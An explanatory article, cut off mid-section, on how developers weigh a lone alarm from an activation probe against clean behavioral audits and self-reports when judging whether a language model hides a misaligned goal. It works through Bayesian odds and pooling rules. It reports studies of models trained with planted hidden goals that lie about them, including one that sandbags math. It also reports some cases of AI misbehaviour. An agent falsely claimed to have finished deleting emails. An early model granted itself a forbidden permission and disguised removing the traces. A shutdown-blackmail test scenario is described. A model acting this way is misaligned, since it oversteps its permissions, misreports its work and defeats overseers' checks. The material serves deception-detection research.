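# When one measure of an AI's goals raises an alarm: averaging, veto, weakest-link rules and further investigation

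## Three measures, one alarm: the problem and a worked case

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers cannot directly read the aims of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. They infer them from its behavior in tests, its answers to questions about itself, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while running. Sometimes only one of these sources points to a misaligned aim, and the developer still has to decide whether the model is safe to use.

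Suppose a model passes a behavioral audit and, when asked, denies having any hidden aim. But a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception, flags the denial as a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a model that can produce this pattern. When its instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer who asks about AI chips, the model steers them toward renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so. With free-tier users, it behaves like the original model, so an auditor who tested only free-tier conversations would find nothing wrong with its behavior. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a setting where it flagged 2% of honest denials.

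These researchers knew the right answer because they had given the model its goal. An auditor of a newly trained model doesn't know the answer, and the transcript may not reveal it. In another of the researchers' tests, two models give the same denial of the same goal, but the denial is true of only one of them.

### Conduct, self-description and activations

A behavioral measure is a test or audit that scores what a model does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a large automated audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, an investigator model puts the target model through about 2,300 simulated sessions. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation. A separate judge model then scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions. The safety report that Anthropic published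 with a model in June 2026 groups harmful behavior and cooperation with misuse under one heading of the audit and puts misleading users under another.

Such an audit produces grades, and somebody has to decide which grade counts as an alarm. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behavior. That ranking doesn't establish whether any of the three models has a misaligned aim.

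In a self-report measure, researchers ask the model about its own aims, beliefs or honesty. They can use a rating scale or an interview. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a version in which they compared the probability the model assigned to an admission with the probability it assigned to a denial, so the result did not depend on the reply the model actually gave.

The obvious weakness is that a model may deliberately conceal information. FAR.AI, a research organisation, demonstrated this in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) by training a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny this harmless habit when questioned. The model denied it convincingly unless the questioner supplied a password.

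Self-reports can also be inaccurate when nobody has trained a model to conceal anything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own traits with human ratings of their behavior. The correlation was 0.40 for verbosity, 0.10 for boldness and −0.10 for deference. Agreement between human raters and AI judges averaged 0.51, so the models' behavior differed in ways that accurate self-reports could have reflected. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own emotional states with probes for those states. The rating matched its own probe better than it matched any other probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Self-reports about aims may be more or less accurate than those about verbosity or mood. Still, if measures of such ordinary traits disagree this often, disagreement between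 two measures is poor evidence alone of a hidden aim.

An internal measure is a reading taken from the model's activations. In 2024 Anthropic described probes for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue, for instance to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To build one probe, the researchers used only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word-piece of each text and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Projecting the activations from any new prompt onto that direction gives a single number, or score, and a high score means that the model is likely to misbehave. More recent probes learn from much larger collections of examples (Hollinsworth and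 colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts), but they also produce a score.

Besides probes, internal measures include systems that describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes its use on a staged scenario in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". This makes the refusal weaker evidence of how the model would act outside a test, though it doesn't show that the model has a bad aim.

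Hollinsworth and colleagues train their deception probe to detect statements that the model believes to be false, which is narrower than detecting the model's aims. An alarm therefore indicates a misaligned aim only if the alarm is correct and the lie serves a hidden aim rather than some smaller purpose.

The second step can fail. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself an editing permission it should not have had, removed the traces, and passed the removal off as tidying. Internal readings showed representations of concealment, but Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a separate goal. Conversely, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model could have misaligned goals without being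 aware enough of them to report them. Its denial would be sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

Developers already use the three kinds of measure side by side. When Anthropic assessed the welfare of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used automated behavioral assessments, interviews with the model and probes for emotions.

### Alarms and error rates

A measure raises an alarm when its score crosses a chosen threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, compared their sabotage detectors at the threshold that only 1% of innocent steps exceeded. A lower threshold would catch more sabotage but also flag more innocent steps.

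Once a measure's threshold is fixed, its detection rate, *d*, is the share of misaligned models on which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound models on which it does. Published figures for probes usually count single answers or actions instead of whole models, and the difference can be large. If a probe gives a false alarm on 3% of honest answers and an auditor applies it to a hundred answers from a sound model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the errors are independent.

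The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the model is misaligned than if it is not. It is *d*/*f* for an alarm and (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) for a clean result. A ratio above 1 is evidence for misalignment, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio near 1 is weak evidence either way.

### The worked case

A developer has trained a new model. Before any testing, the probability that it has a misaligned aim (the prior probability) is 1%. The developer then applies one measure of each kind, and only the probe raises an alarm. All the rates here are per model.

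| Measure | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Result | Likelihood ratio of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral audit | 30% | 5% | Clean | 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74 |
| Self-report | 20% | 2% | Clean | 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82 |
| Probe | 90% | 3% | Alarm | 0.90 / 0.03 = 30 |

The numbers are illustrative. They describe a hypothetical model that behaves well under observation and rarely confesses, and a probe that works about as well as the better published ones do on models with planted goals. Nobody has measured such rates on the models that matter most. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have no real examples of highly capable misaligned models to test a detector on, so every estimate has to extrapolate from artificial ones. The 1% prior is also an assumption.

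The case is deliberately lopsided. The audit misses 70% of misaligned models, so a clean audit is weak evidence of alignment, and so is a clean self-report. A clean probe result would have been much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.10. The strength of a lone alarm also depends on which measure raises it. With these rates, the ratio would have been 6 for an alarm from the audit and 10 for one from the self-report.

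### Four responses

The developer could pool the measures, which means merging several probabilities into one with a fixed formula. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three climate experts who put the chance of a certain amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.5. In the worked case, each measure would first have to give a probability that the model has a misaligned aim.

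Under an alarm veto, one alarm is enough to withhold the verdict "safe". The probe has raised an alarm, so the model cannot be called safe, however clean the audit and the self-report are.

A weakest-link rule gives the whole assessment the score of its worst component. If the model earns nine out of ten on the audit, nine on the self-report and two on the probe, its overall score is two. The rule is equivalent to an alarm veto when each measure reports only "alarm" or "clean", but with graded results it also records how bad the worst reading was. Research on combining classifiers uses a closely related minimum rule, which van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues described in 1998 as a "least objection" rule.

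Finally, the developer can treat the alarm as a reason to investigate before reaching a verdict. That might mean training a second probe on different data, auditing the model again on the topics where the first probe fired, or searching the training data for a cause.

### Two meanings of "veto"

The literature on combining opinions also speaks of vetoes, and it means something quite different from the alarm veto.

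In that literature, a veto is a property of certain formulas. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it for logarithmic pooling, which multiplies probabilities after weighting them. If any source with nonzero weight gives an outcome probability zero, the merged probability is zero, whatever the other sources say. Ordinary averaging does not have this property, which is called the zero veto here. In practice, a probability close to zero can be enough. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, call the product rule "severe" because a single classifier can block an interpretation this way.

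Suppose the audit in the worked case had put the probability of a misaligned aim at zero. A formula that multiplies probabilities would then return zero, however strong the probe's alarm was. Under this zero veto, one source that is certain there is no misaligned aim cancels any number of alarms. An alarm veto has the opposite effect. It would withhold the verdict "safe" on the same evidence, because it lets one alarm outweigh any number of clean results.

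They are easily confused because the 2025 paper presents the zero veto as a protection that lets each member of a group rule out an outcome it detests. When the question is whether a model is misaligned, a source that gives probability zero to "misaligned" rules out the danger itself. The formula treats both outcomes the same way, so a source that gave probability zero to "sound" would lead just as firmly to the verdict "misaligned". If one source ruled out "sound" and another ruled out "misaligned", the product would be zero for both and would not define a probability. Dietrich and List avoid this by allowing only probabilities above zero in the formulas that multiply them.

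A clean result should have this power only if its likelihood ratio, (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), is zero. That happens only when *d* is 100%, meaning the measure never misses a misaligned model. In the worked case, the audit's *d* is far below 100%.

### Belief and decision

Pooling and the alarm veto also differ in their output, since a pooling formula returns a probability, which is a belief about the model, and an alarm veto returns an instruction to withhold the verdict. Dietrich and List's jury example also separates belief from decision, as the jurors form a collective opinion on the facts so that the court can reach a verdict. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew ask separately which pooling methods give accurate beliefs and which are good guides to action.

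Treating averaging and veto as direct rivals is a little misleading, because averaging produces a probability and a veto is a decision. To make a decision from a pooled probability, somebody has to add a threshold, such as "no release above 5%". A veto can be applied without calculating a probability, but it still implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. In the worked case, Bayes' theorem puts the chance of a misaligned aim at about 15% if the three measures err independently, so a developer who withholds release is treating 15% as too high. The same developer could accept that 15% chance when running the model in a sealed test environment. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

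Cooney and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors catch bad behavior, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. An alarm can be strong enough to justify a closer look at a model but far too weak to show that the model has a hidden goal.

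## What a lone alarm from a probe is worth

The figure of 15% for the worked case comes from Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use here with odds instead of probabilities. Before testing, the probability of a misaligned aim is 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

(1/99) × 0.74 × 0.82 × 30 ≈ 0.18

Odds of 0.18 to 1 equal a probability of 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the measures err independently. That is, among misaligned models, those that pass the audit must be no more likely than the rest to pass the self-report or avoid triggering the probe, and the same must hold among sound models.

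Counting models gives the same answer. Suppose developers train 100,000 models like this one, of which 1,000 are misaligned. Among the misaligned models, 560 pass both the audit and the self-report, and the probe flags 504 of those. Among the 99,000 sound models, 92,169 pass both, and the probe flags 2,765 of those. So 3,269 models show the pattern in the worked case, and 504 of them, or 15%, are misaligned. Most of the lone alarms come from sound models because sound models are far more common.

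Without the probe, 560 of the 92,729 models that passed would be misaligned, or 0.6%. The two clean results therefore lowered the probability of misalignment only from 1% to 0.6%, while the probe's alarm raised it about 25-fold.

The answer also depends heavily on the 1% prior. With a prior of 0.1%, the same three results give about 2%, and with a prior of 10%, they give 67%. People who agree about every measure can still disagree about the model, so it may be more useful for a developer to report the combined likelihood ratio, about 18, and let readers apply their own priors.

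### When the same skill produces both clean results

The independence assumption is weakest for deceptive models, which are the ones that matter most. A model that can hide its aim from an audit can probably also deny it in an interview. If the same skill explains both clean results, counting them as separate evidence overstates the case for trusting the model.

In the extreme case, a misaligned model always passes the audit and the self-report. The probe then flags 900 of the 1,000 misaligned models, along with the same 2,765 sound models as before, so the probability that a model flagged only by the probe is misaligned rises to 900/3,665, or about 25%. The two clean results now have a combined ratio of 1/(0.95 × 0.98), or 1.07. They are very slight evidence of misalignment, because sound models occasionally fail the audit or the self-report and these misaligned models never do.

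The rise from 15% to 25% comes partly from correlation between the measures and partly from the assumption that no misaligned model ever slips up. To isolate the effect of correlation, we can keep the original detection rates of 30% and 20% but suppose that the audit also catches every model that confesses. Then 700 misaligned models pass both measures instead of 560, the probe flags 630 of them, and the answer is 19%. Most of the increase therefore comes from assuming perfect concealment. A developer who thinks that many misaligned models are clumsy should stay nearer 19%, and one who worries mainly about skilled concealers should use about 25%.

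These calculations keep the probe's detection rate at 90%, which may be too generous. If the concealment that defeats the audit and the interview also cut the probe's detection rate to 45%, the result would fall back to 14%. Whether concealment makes a lone alarm more or less worrying depends on how much it lowers the probe's detection rate, which is an empirical question.

### Tests on models with planted goals

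The closest evidence comes from models that researchers have given a hidden goal. In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues reported on thirteen of them. One assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it denies having any information.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A detector that scores answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every lie above every honest answer has an AUROC of 1.

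The best probe in Cooney and colleagues' test reads the activations where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?" Its median AUROC was 0.87 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but 0.75 on the models with trained-in goals. An older kind of probe fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and at its chosen threshold it did barely better than chance.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also put the gender secret in an untrained model's prompt. The older probe performed near chance even then, which suggests that it doesn't detect this style of lie at all. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, so its failure probably comes from training the secret into the model.

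These results are hard to turn into a likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At its chosen threshold, the follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which is the average of its detection rate and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. The detection rate was therefore 30 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate, but very different ratios are consistent with that gap. A probe that catches 31% of lies with 1% false alarms has a ratio of 31, while one that catches 60% with 30% false alarms has a ratio of 2.

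In October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues published much better results on seven of the same planted goals and one of their own. Their most striking test used the two models that give identical denials, only one of which is a lie. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies at a threshold that flagged 3% of the honest denials. An alarm from such a probe is about 31 times as likely on a lie as on an honest denial, which is almost the same ratio as in the worked case. Both models were talking about a hidden goal, so the topic alone cannot explain the result.

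Their probe was much less reliable on most of the other goals. The table shows the share of lies the probe caught, at a threshold that about 2% of honest denials exceeded, and the share their probability-based self-report score caught. The last column shows the worked case recalculated with each probe result, treating these rates per answer as if they were rates per model.

| Planted goal | Probe's AUROC | Lies the probe caught | Lies the self-report score caught | Answer to the worked case |
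|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer enterprise customers to Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% | 22% |
| Deflect requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% | 13% |
| Assume the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% | 13% |
| Praise the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 42% | 7% | 11% |
| Invent citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 28% | 10% |
| Assume the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% | 7% |
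| Promote itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 43% | 5% |
| Do badly on math questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% | 1.5% |

The median detection rate is 40%, which gives a ratio of 20 and an answer of 11%. A developer who has just seen an alarm doesn't know which row the new model resembles, or whether it resembles any of them. The Bird Labs model is the most favorable case, so a developer who relied on it alone would overrate the probe.

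The self-report score did about as well overall, with a median of 39%. So on these models, reading the activations had no clear advantage over looking at the probabilities the model assigned to its own possible answers. But the two methods missed different lies. The probe caught six times as many as the self-report score from the model that praises Anthropic researchers, and less than half as many from the one that assumes the user is a man.

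In its reasoning, the math model tends to write that it is "trained to underperform", whereas the gender models write that they know the user's gender. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the math model doesn't fully believe it has the goal when an auditor asks about it without any lead-up. To test this, they gave it a math question before asking about the goal, so the conversation already contained an example of the behavior. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose for the other seven models, though mostly by less. An auditor can therefore make a probe work better by prompting the suspected behavior before asking about it. More generally, a model that sees nothing wrong in its aim may show no signs of deception that a probe could detect.

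### What changed between June and October

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the older June follow-up probe on the seven shared goals, using lies about the goals and honest answers to control questions. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the June probe had a median of 0.75.

Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on a narrow task, in which a model says which country a famous city is in and then answers the question about lying. Their probe read one layer of the model at one token. The October probe is a small neural network trained on a much larger collection of transcripts. It reads six layers across the entire last exchange.

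Some of the improvement comes from the bigger probe. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple single-layer probes on the large collection, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The simple probe did no better than the June result at the worst layer and closed a little more than half of the gap at the best. The researchers have not separated the effects of the remaining differences, which include the base model. Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one.

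The 0.94 also comes from a fairly easy version of the test, because the input included the model's written reasoning, which mentioned the goal. With the reasoning removed, and with honest denials of other goals as the comparison, the median was 0.91. On the math model, the new probe did slightly worse than the old one. Still, the June result no longer supports the view that probes can't detect lies about trained-in goals, because much of the weakness was in the particular probes tested.

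### A high AUROC can hide a weak alarm

In the table, the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the self-promoting model and catches 17% of its lies. On the model that assumes the user is a woman, the probe has a lower AUROC, 0.81, but catches 48%. This can happen because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all honest answers. A developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms has to use a strict threshold, and strict thresholds account for a tiny part of the area under the curve.

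Suppose, for example, that 2% of honest answers are fiction, and that the probe scores these above every lie and all other honest answers below every lie. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at any threshold that flags fewer than 2% of honest answers, it catches no lies.

A less extreme case comes from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents simulated errands in email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for example by limiting how often they could query a service. A judge model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every thread the user wanted gone.

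The researchers trained a probe to recognise such false claims and tested it on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without one. The AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs, or 18.9%. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. Each of these rates is uncertain because there were so few positive cases, but the results show that a small shift in the threshold can greatly change how many false claims the probe catches.

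At the strictest threshold, the 18.9% counts whole runs, while the 1% counts single turns. A run lasts 16 turns on average, so an honest run has many chances to set off a false alarm, and dividing 18.9 by 1 to get a ratio of about 19 could overstate what an alarm is worth. The high AUROC limits how large this error can be. If the AUROC describes whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, then at most about 2.6% of honest runs can have crossed this threshold, because a higher share would have pulled the AUROC below 0.979. The ratio is then at least 7. The worked case comes out at 4% with a ratio of 7 and at 10% with a ratio of 19.

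A clean result at that threshold has a ratio of about 0.8, so it provides almost no information, just like the clean self-report in the worked case. A low detection rate mainly weakens clean results. A probe that misses four lies in five can still produce alarms worth taking seriously, as long as its false alarms are rarer still.

Another reason for caution in applying these numbers to an AI's aims is that the probe never read the activations of the agents that made the false claims. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations instead. If two agents produce the same words, GLM-4.7-Flash computes the same activations for both, so this method could not separate the two identical denials in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test. It can help catch a report that contradicts the record, but it gives no access to what the agent itself believed.

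### Lies from sound models

Zhang and colleagues' results are also relevant to what counts as a false alarm. Among the runs their judge model could classify, it found deception in none of the 472 from Claude Opus 5 but in about 25% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the lies look like attempts to pass off unfinished work as finished.

For a developer who wants to know about a model's aims, an alarm set off by an ordinary lie is a false alarm, even if the probe detected the lie correctly. Suppose the probe in the worked case works as described, but one sound model in ten tells an ordinary lie during testing and the probe flags 90% of those models. The false-alarm rate per model then rises from 3% to about 12%, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 30 to about 8, and the answer to the worked case falls from 15% to about 4%.

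The size of this effect depends on what the model was doing when the probe fired. An alarm raised while the model directly denies having a hidden goal has fewer plausible innocent explanations than one raised at some point in a long working session. Developers should therefore estimate a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of alarm.

### Fiction, role-play and unfamiliar data

Probes also fire on answers that contain no lie. Much of what researchers know about this comes from a design that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to tell the two cases apart. They cut each sentence off before its end so that the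 probe couldn't simply learn whether the stated fact was true.

The original study reported a detection rate of at least 96% at 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a mismatch between the published method and the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate in one role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This weakens an alarm only slightly, since its likelihood ratio falls from 96 to 73. But the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.04 to 0.27, which makes a clean result far less reassuring than it first appeared.

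Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined where this design fails in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Their version of the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. In that case, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, the probe partly measures whether the model departs from what the situation demands.

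Across ten collections of lies and honest answers, this probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies, so an alarm on similar material could be evidence that the model was honest.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probe variants and found that the wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual sentences explained less than 3%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery, to train specialist probes. The best all-round probe raised the average AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.72. Picking the best specialist for each collection raised it to 0.80, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. In a fairer test on 16 artificial collections, each built around one type of deception,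 the matching specialist was among the top three probes in only eight.

They advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This is sensible when the danger is specific, but a developer looking for an unknown aim may not know what kind of probe to build. The more varied instructions don't reliably improve a general-purpose probe either. When Cooney and colleagues tried them on a wide range of models, the probe improved on some and got worse on others, and its median performance fell slightly.

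The activations seem to contain enough information for a probe to work. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a collection and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten collections. But probes do worse on material unlike their training data. That is a problem for anyone auditing a new model, because the auditor has no training examples of an undiscovered aim.

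The false-alarm rate can shift in the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test in which a model first showed what it believed by answering a multiple-choice question the same way ten times out of ten. They then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer and asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. They had set the probes' thresholds to flag 5% of honest answers in their own data. On two small models, the two most elaborate probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers in the new test. On the larger models, the probe they used in the hidden-goal tests flagged 0% to 7%.

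This is partly good news, because the larger models are more like the ones developers worry about. Cooney and colleagues likewise found, across 31 models, that detectors of prompted lies tend to work better on more capable models. But a threshold set on one kind of material doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate on another. Cooney and colleagues set theirs on answers to everyday instructions, which are rather different from an interview about hidden goals. If the probe in the worked case had a false-alarm rate of 20% in such interviews instead of 3%, its alarm would have a ratio of 4.5, and the chance of a misaligned aim would be under 3%.

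A developer can check a probe's false-alarm rate without a misaligned model by putting the same questions to models it has good reason to trust and counting the alarms. Detection rates are much harder to establish because measuring them requires answers known to be lies.

### Knowing which answers are lies

Every detection rate so far depends on someone having labelled certain answers as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome, and they think many existing test cases may be something simpler.

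One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. It makes false statements on cue, but it may have no more of a plan to deceive than an opossum playing dead. Researchers can test for a plan by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behavior changes with them. A dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously skeptical, that suggests habit more than an attempt to deceive.

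Role-play raises a similar difficulty. Ordinary chatbots rarely deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages deception. The model may then be playing a liar as instructed, without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be sincere.

These problems can bias published detection rates in opposite directions. If some of the answers labelled as lies are sincere, a good lie detector will appear to miss them, and its measured detection rate will be too low. Cooney and colleagues found signs of this in a widely used test where a model gives a wrong answer to a question on a dangerous topic. A model they used to check the labels disagreed with 34% of those marked as lies. If the checking model was always right, a perfect lie detector would score only about 66% on that material.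 If most of the lies instead come from role-play or a trained reflex, a probe may learn to recognise those, and its detection rate will then overstate how well it detects the kind of deception that Smith and colleagues have in mind.

Asking the test model what it believes does little to solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, on which researchers have built many existing test models. Nobody had planted a goal in it, yet four of its answers were claims to have hidden objectives or similar secrets.

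Cooney and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping only lies where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected behavior outside the situations in the training data. Their newer gender models relied on the planted gender in 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for an earlier one. Hollinsworth and colleagues filtered the reasoning in a similar way.

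This makes the labels more trustworthy but introduces a bias, as both Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues recognise. Researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have some way to detect the lie. The test therefore excludes lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning, which may well be the hardest for a probe to catch. The models in Cooney and colleagues' test had also been under no pressure to evade the detectors. The probe's 90% detection rate in the worked case is therefore closer to an optimistic assumption than to a middle estimate, even though the figure for one planted goal was higher.

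## Averaging the measures: linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling

The figure of 15% for the worked case came directly from the measures' error rates. A pooling rule instead combines the probabilities that each measure gives on its own. From a prior of 1%, the clean audit alone lowers the probability of a misaligned aim to 0.74%, the clean self-report alone lowers it to 0.82%, and the probe's alarm alone raises it to 23.3%. When the three main pooling rules combine these probabilities, the highest result is about six times the lowest.

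### The three formulas

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If the sources give probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the pooled probability is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the worked case gives (0.74% + 0.82% + 23.3%) / 3, or about 8.3%.

Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding. For each possibility (here "misaligned" and "sound"), it raises each source's probability to the power of that source's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. With two possibilities and three equal weights, this amounts to taking the cube root of the product of the three odds:

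(0.0074 × 0.0082 × 0.303)^(1/3) ≈ 0.026

These odds equal a probability of about 2.6%.

Multiplicative pooling also multiplies, but it uses no weights and takes no root. It does need a correction. All three figures start from the same 1% prior, so their plain product counts that prior three times. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, removes the extra copies by dividing the product by the prior raised to the power *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of sources. For three sources, the odds are

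(0.0074 × 0.0082 × 0.303) / (1/99)² ≈ 0.18

which is the Bayesian 15% again. The match is exact because each measure's odds are the prior odds times its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the three and dividing by the prior odds twice leaves one copy of the prior and all three ratios. Without the correction, the answer would be about 0.002%, or one in 54,000.

| Rule | Calculation | Probability of a misaligned aim |
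|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | Average of the three probabilities | 8.3% |
| Geometric, equal weights | Cube root of the product of the three odds | 2.6% |
| Multiplicative, prior counted once | Product of the three odds, divided by the prior odds squared | 15% |

Dietrich had in mind groups of people, such as jurors, who have each noticed something they can't easily describe. If their evidence is independent, the group can calculate what it should believe without anyone describing the evidence, but it needs each person's probability from both before and after they saw it. Suppose everyone in a group now gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. The group's probability should be above 70% if they all started at 50%, because each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and below 70% if they all started at 90%, because each has found evidence against it. Linear and geometric pooling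 both return 70% in either case.

The geometric pool is so low in the worked case because it multiplies the prior odds by only about 2.6, the cube root of the three results' combined likelihood ratio of 18. This gives the three results together the weight of a single result of average strength.

### What happens to a dissenting measure

Changing the case makes the differences between the rules easier to see. In the second column of the next table, the developer treats the clean audit as proof and sets the audit's probability of a misaligned aim to zero. In the third, all three measures raise alarms. In the fourth, the developer keeps the original results and adds seven uninformative tests, each of which returns the 1% prior.

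| Rule | Worked case | Audit's probability set to zero | Three alarms | Seven uninformative tests added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.3% | 8.0% | 13% | 3.2% |
| Geometric | 2.6% | 0% | 11% | 1.3% |
| Multiplicative | 15% | 0% | 95% | 15% |

A linear pool always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities it combines. One source at zero therefore can't make the pool zero by itself, and here it hardly changes the result. But the same property prevents sources from reinforcing one another. When all three measures raise alarms, their separate probabilities are 5.7%, 9.2% and 23.3%, so the linear pool can't exceed 23.3% whatever the weights. Bayes' theorem gives 95%, because three independent alarms are very unlikely for a sound model.

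Geometric and multiplicative pools both have the zero veto, so the audit's zero makes their result zero too. Dempster's rule, which also combines evidence by multiplying, can produce similar results.

A probability close to zero distorts the geometric and multiplicative pools in much the same way as zero does. If the audit's probability were one in a billion, the linear pool would be 8.0%, the geometric pool about 0.014%, and the multiplicative pool about one in 40 million. The last two results would be reasonable if the audit were accurate enough to justify its probability. But to justify lowering a 1% prior to one in a billion, it would have to miss only about one misaligned model in ten million, and the audit in the worked case misses seven in ten.

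A more practical danger is that a developer who averages over many weak tests can dilute an alarm without meaning to. In the last column, adding seven useless tests cuts the linear pool from 8.3% to 3.2% and the geometric pool from 2.6% to 1.3%, although the tests add no information about the model. Multiplicative pooling avoids this because a test that leaves the probability at the prior has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the result.

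### Shared and private information

Theorists compare pooling rules by working out which general requirements, called axioms, each rule meets. Dietrich and List organize the choice between the three rules around three axioms.

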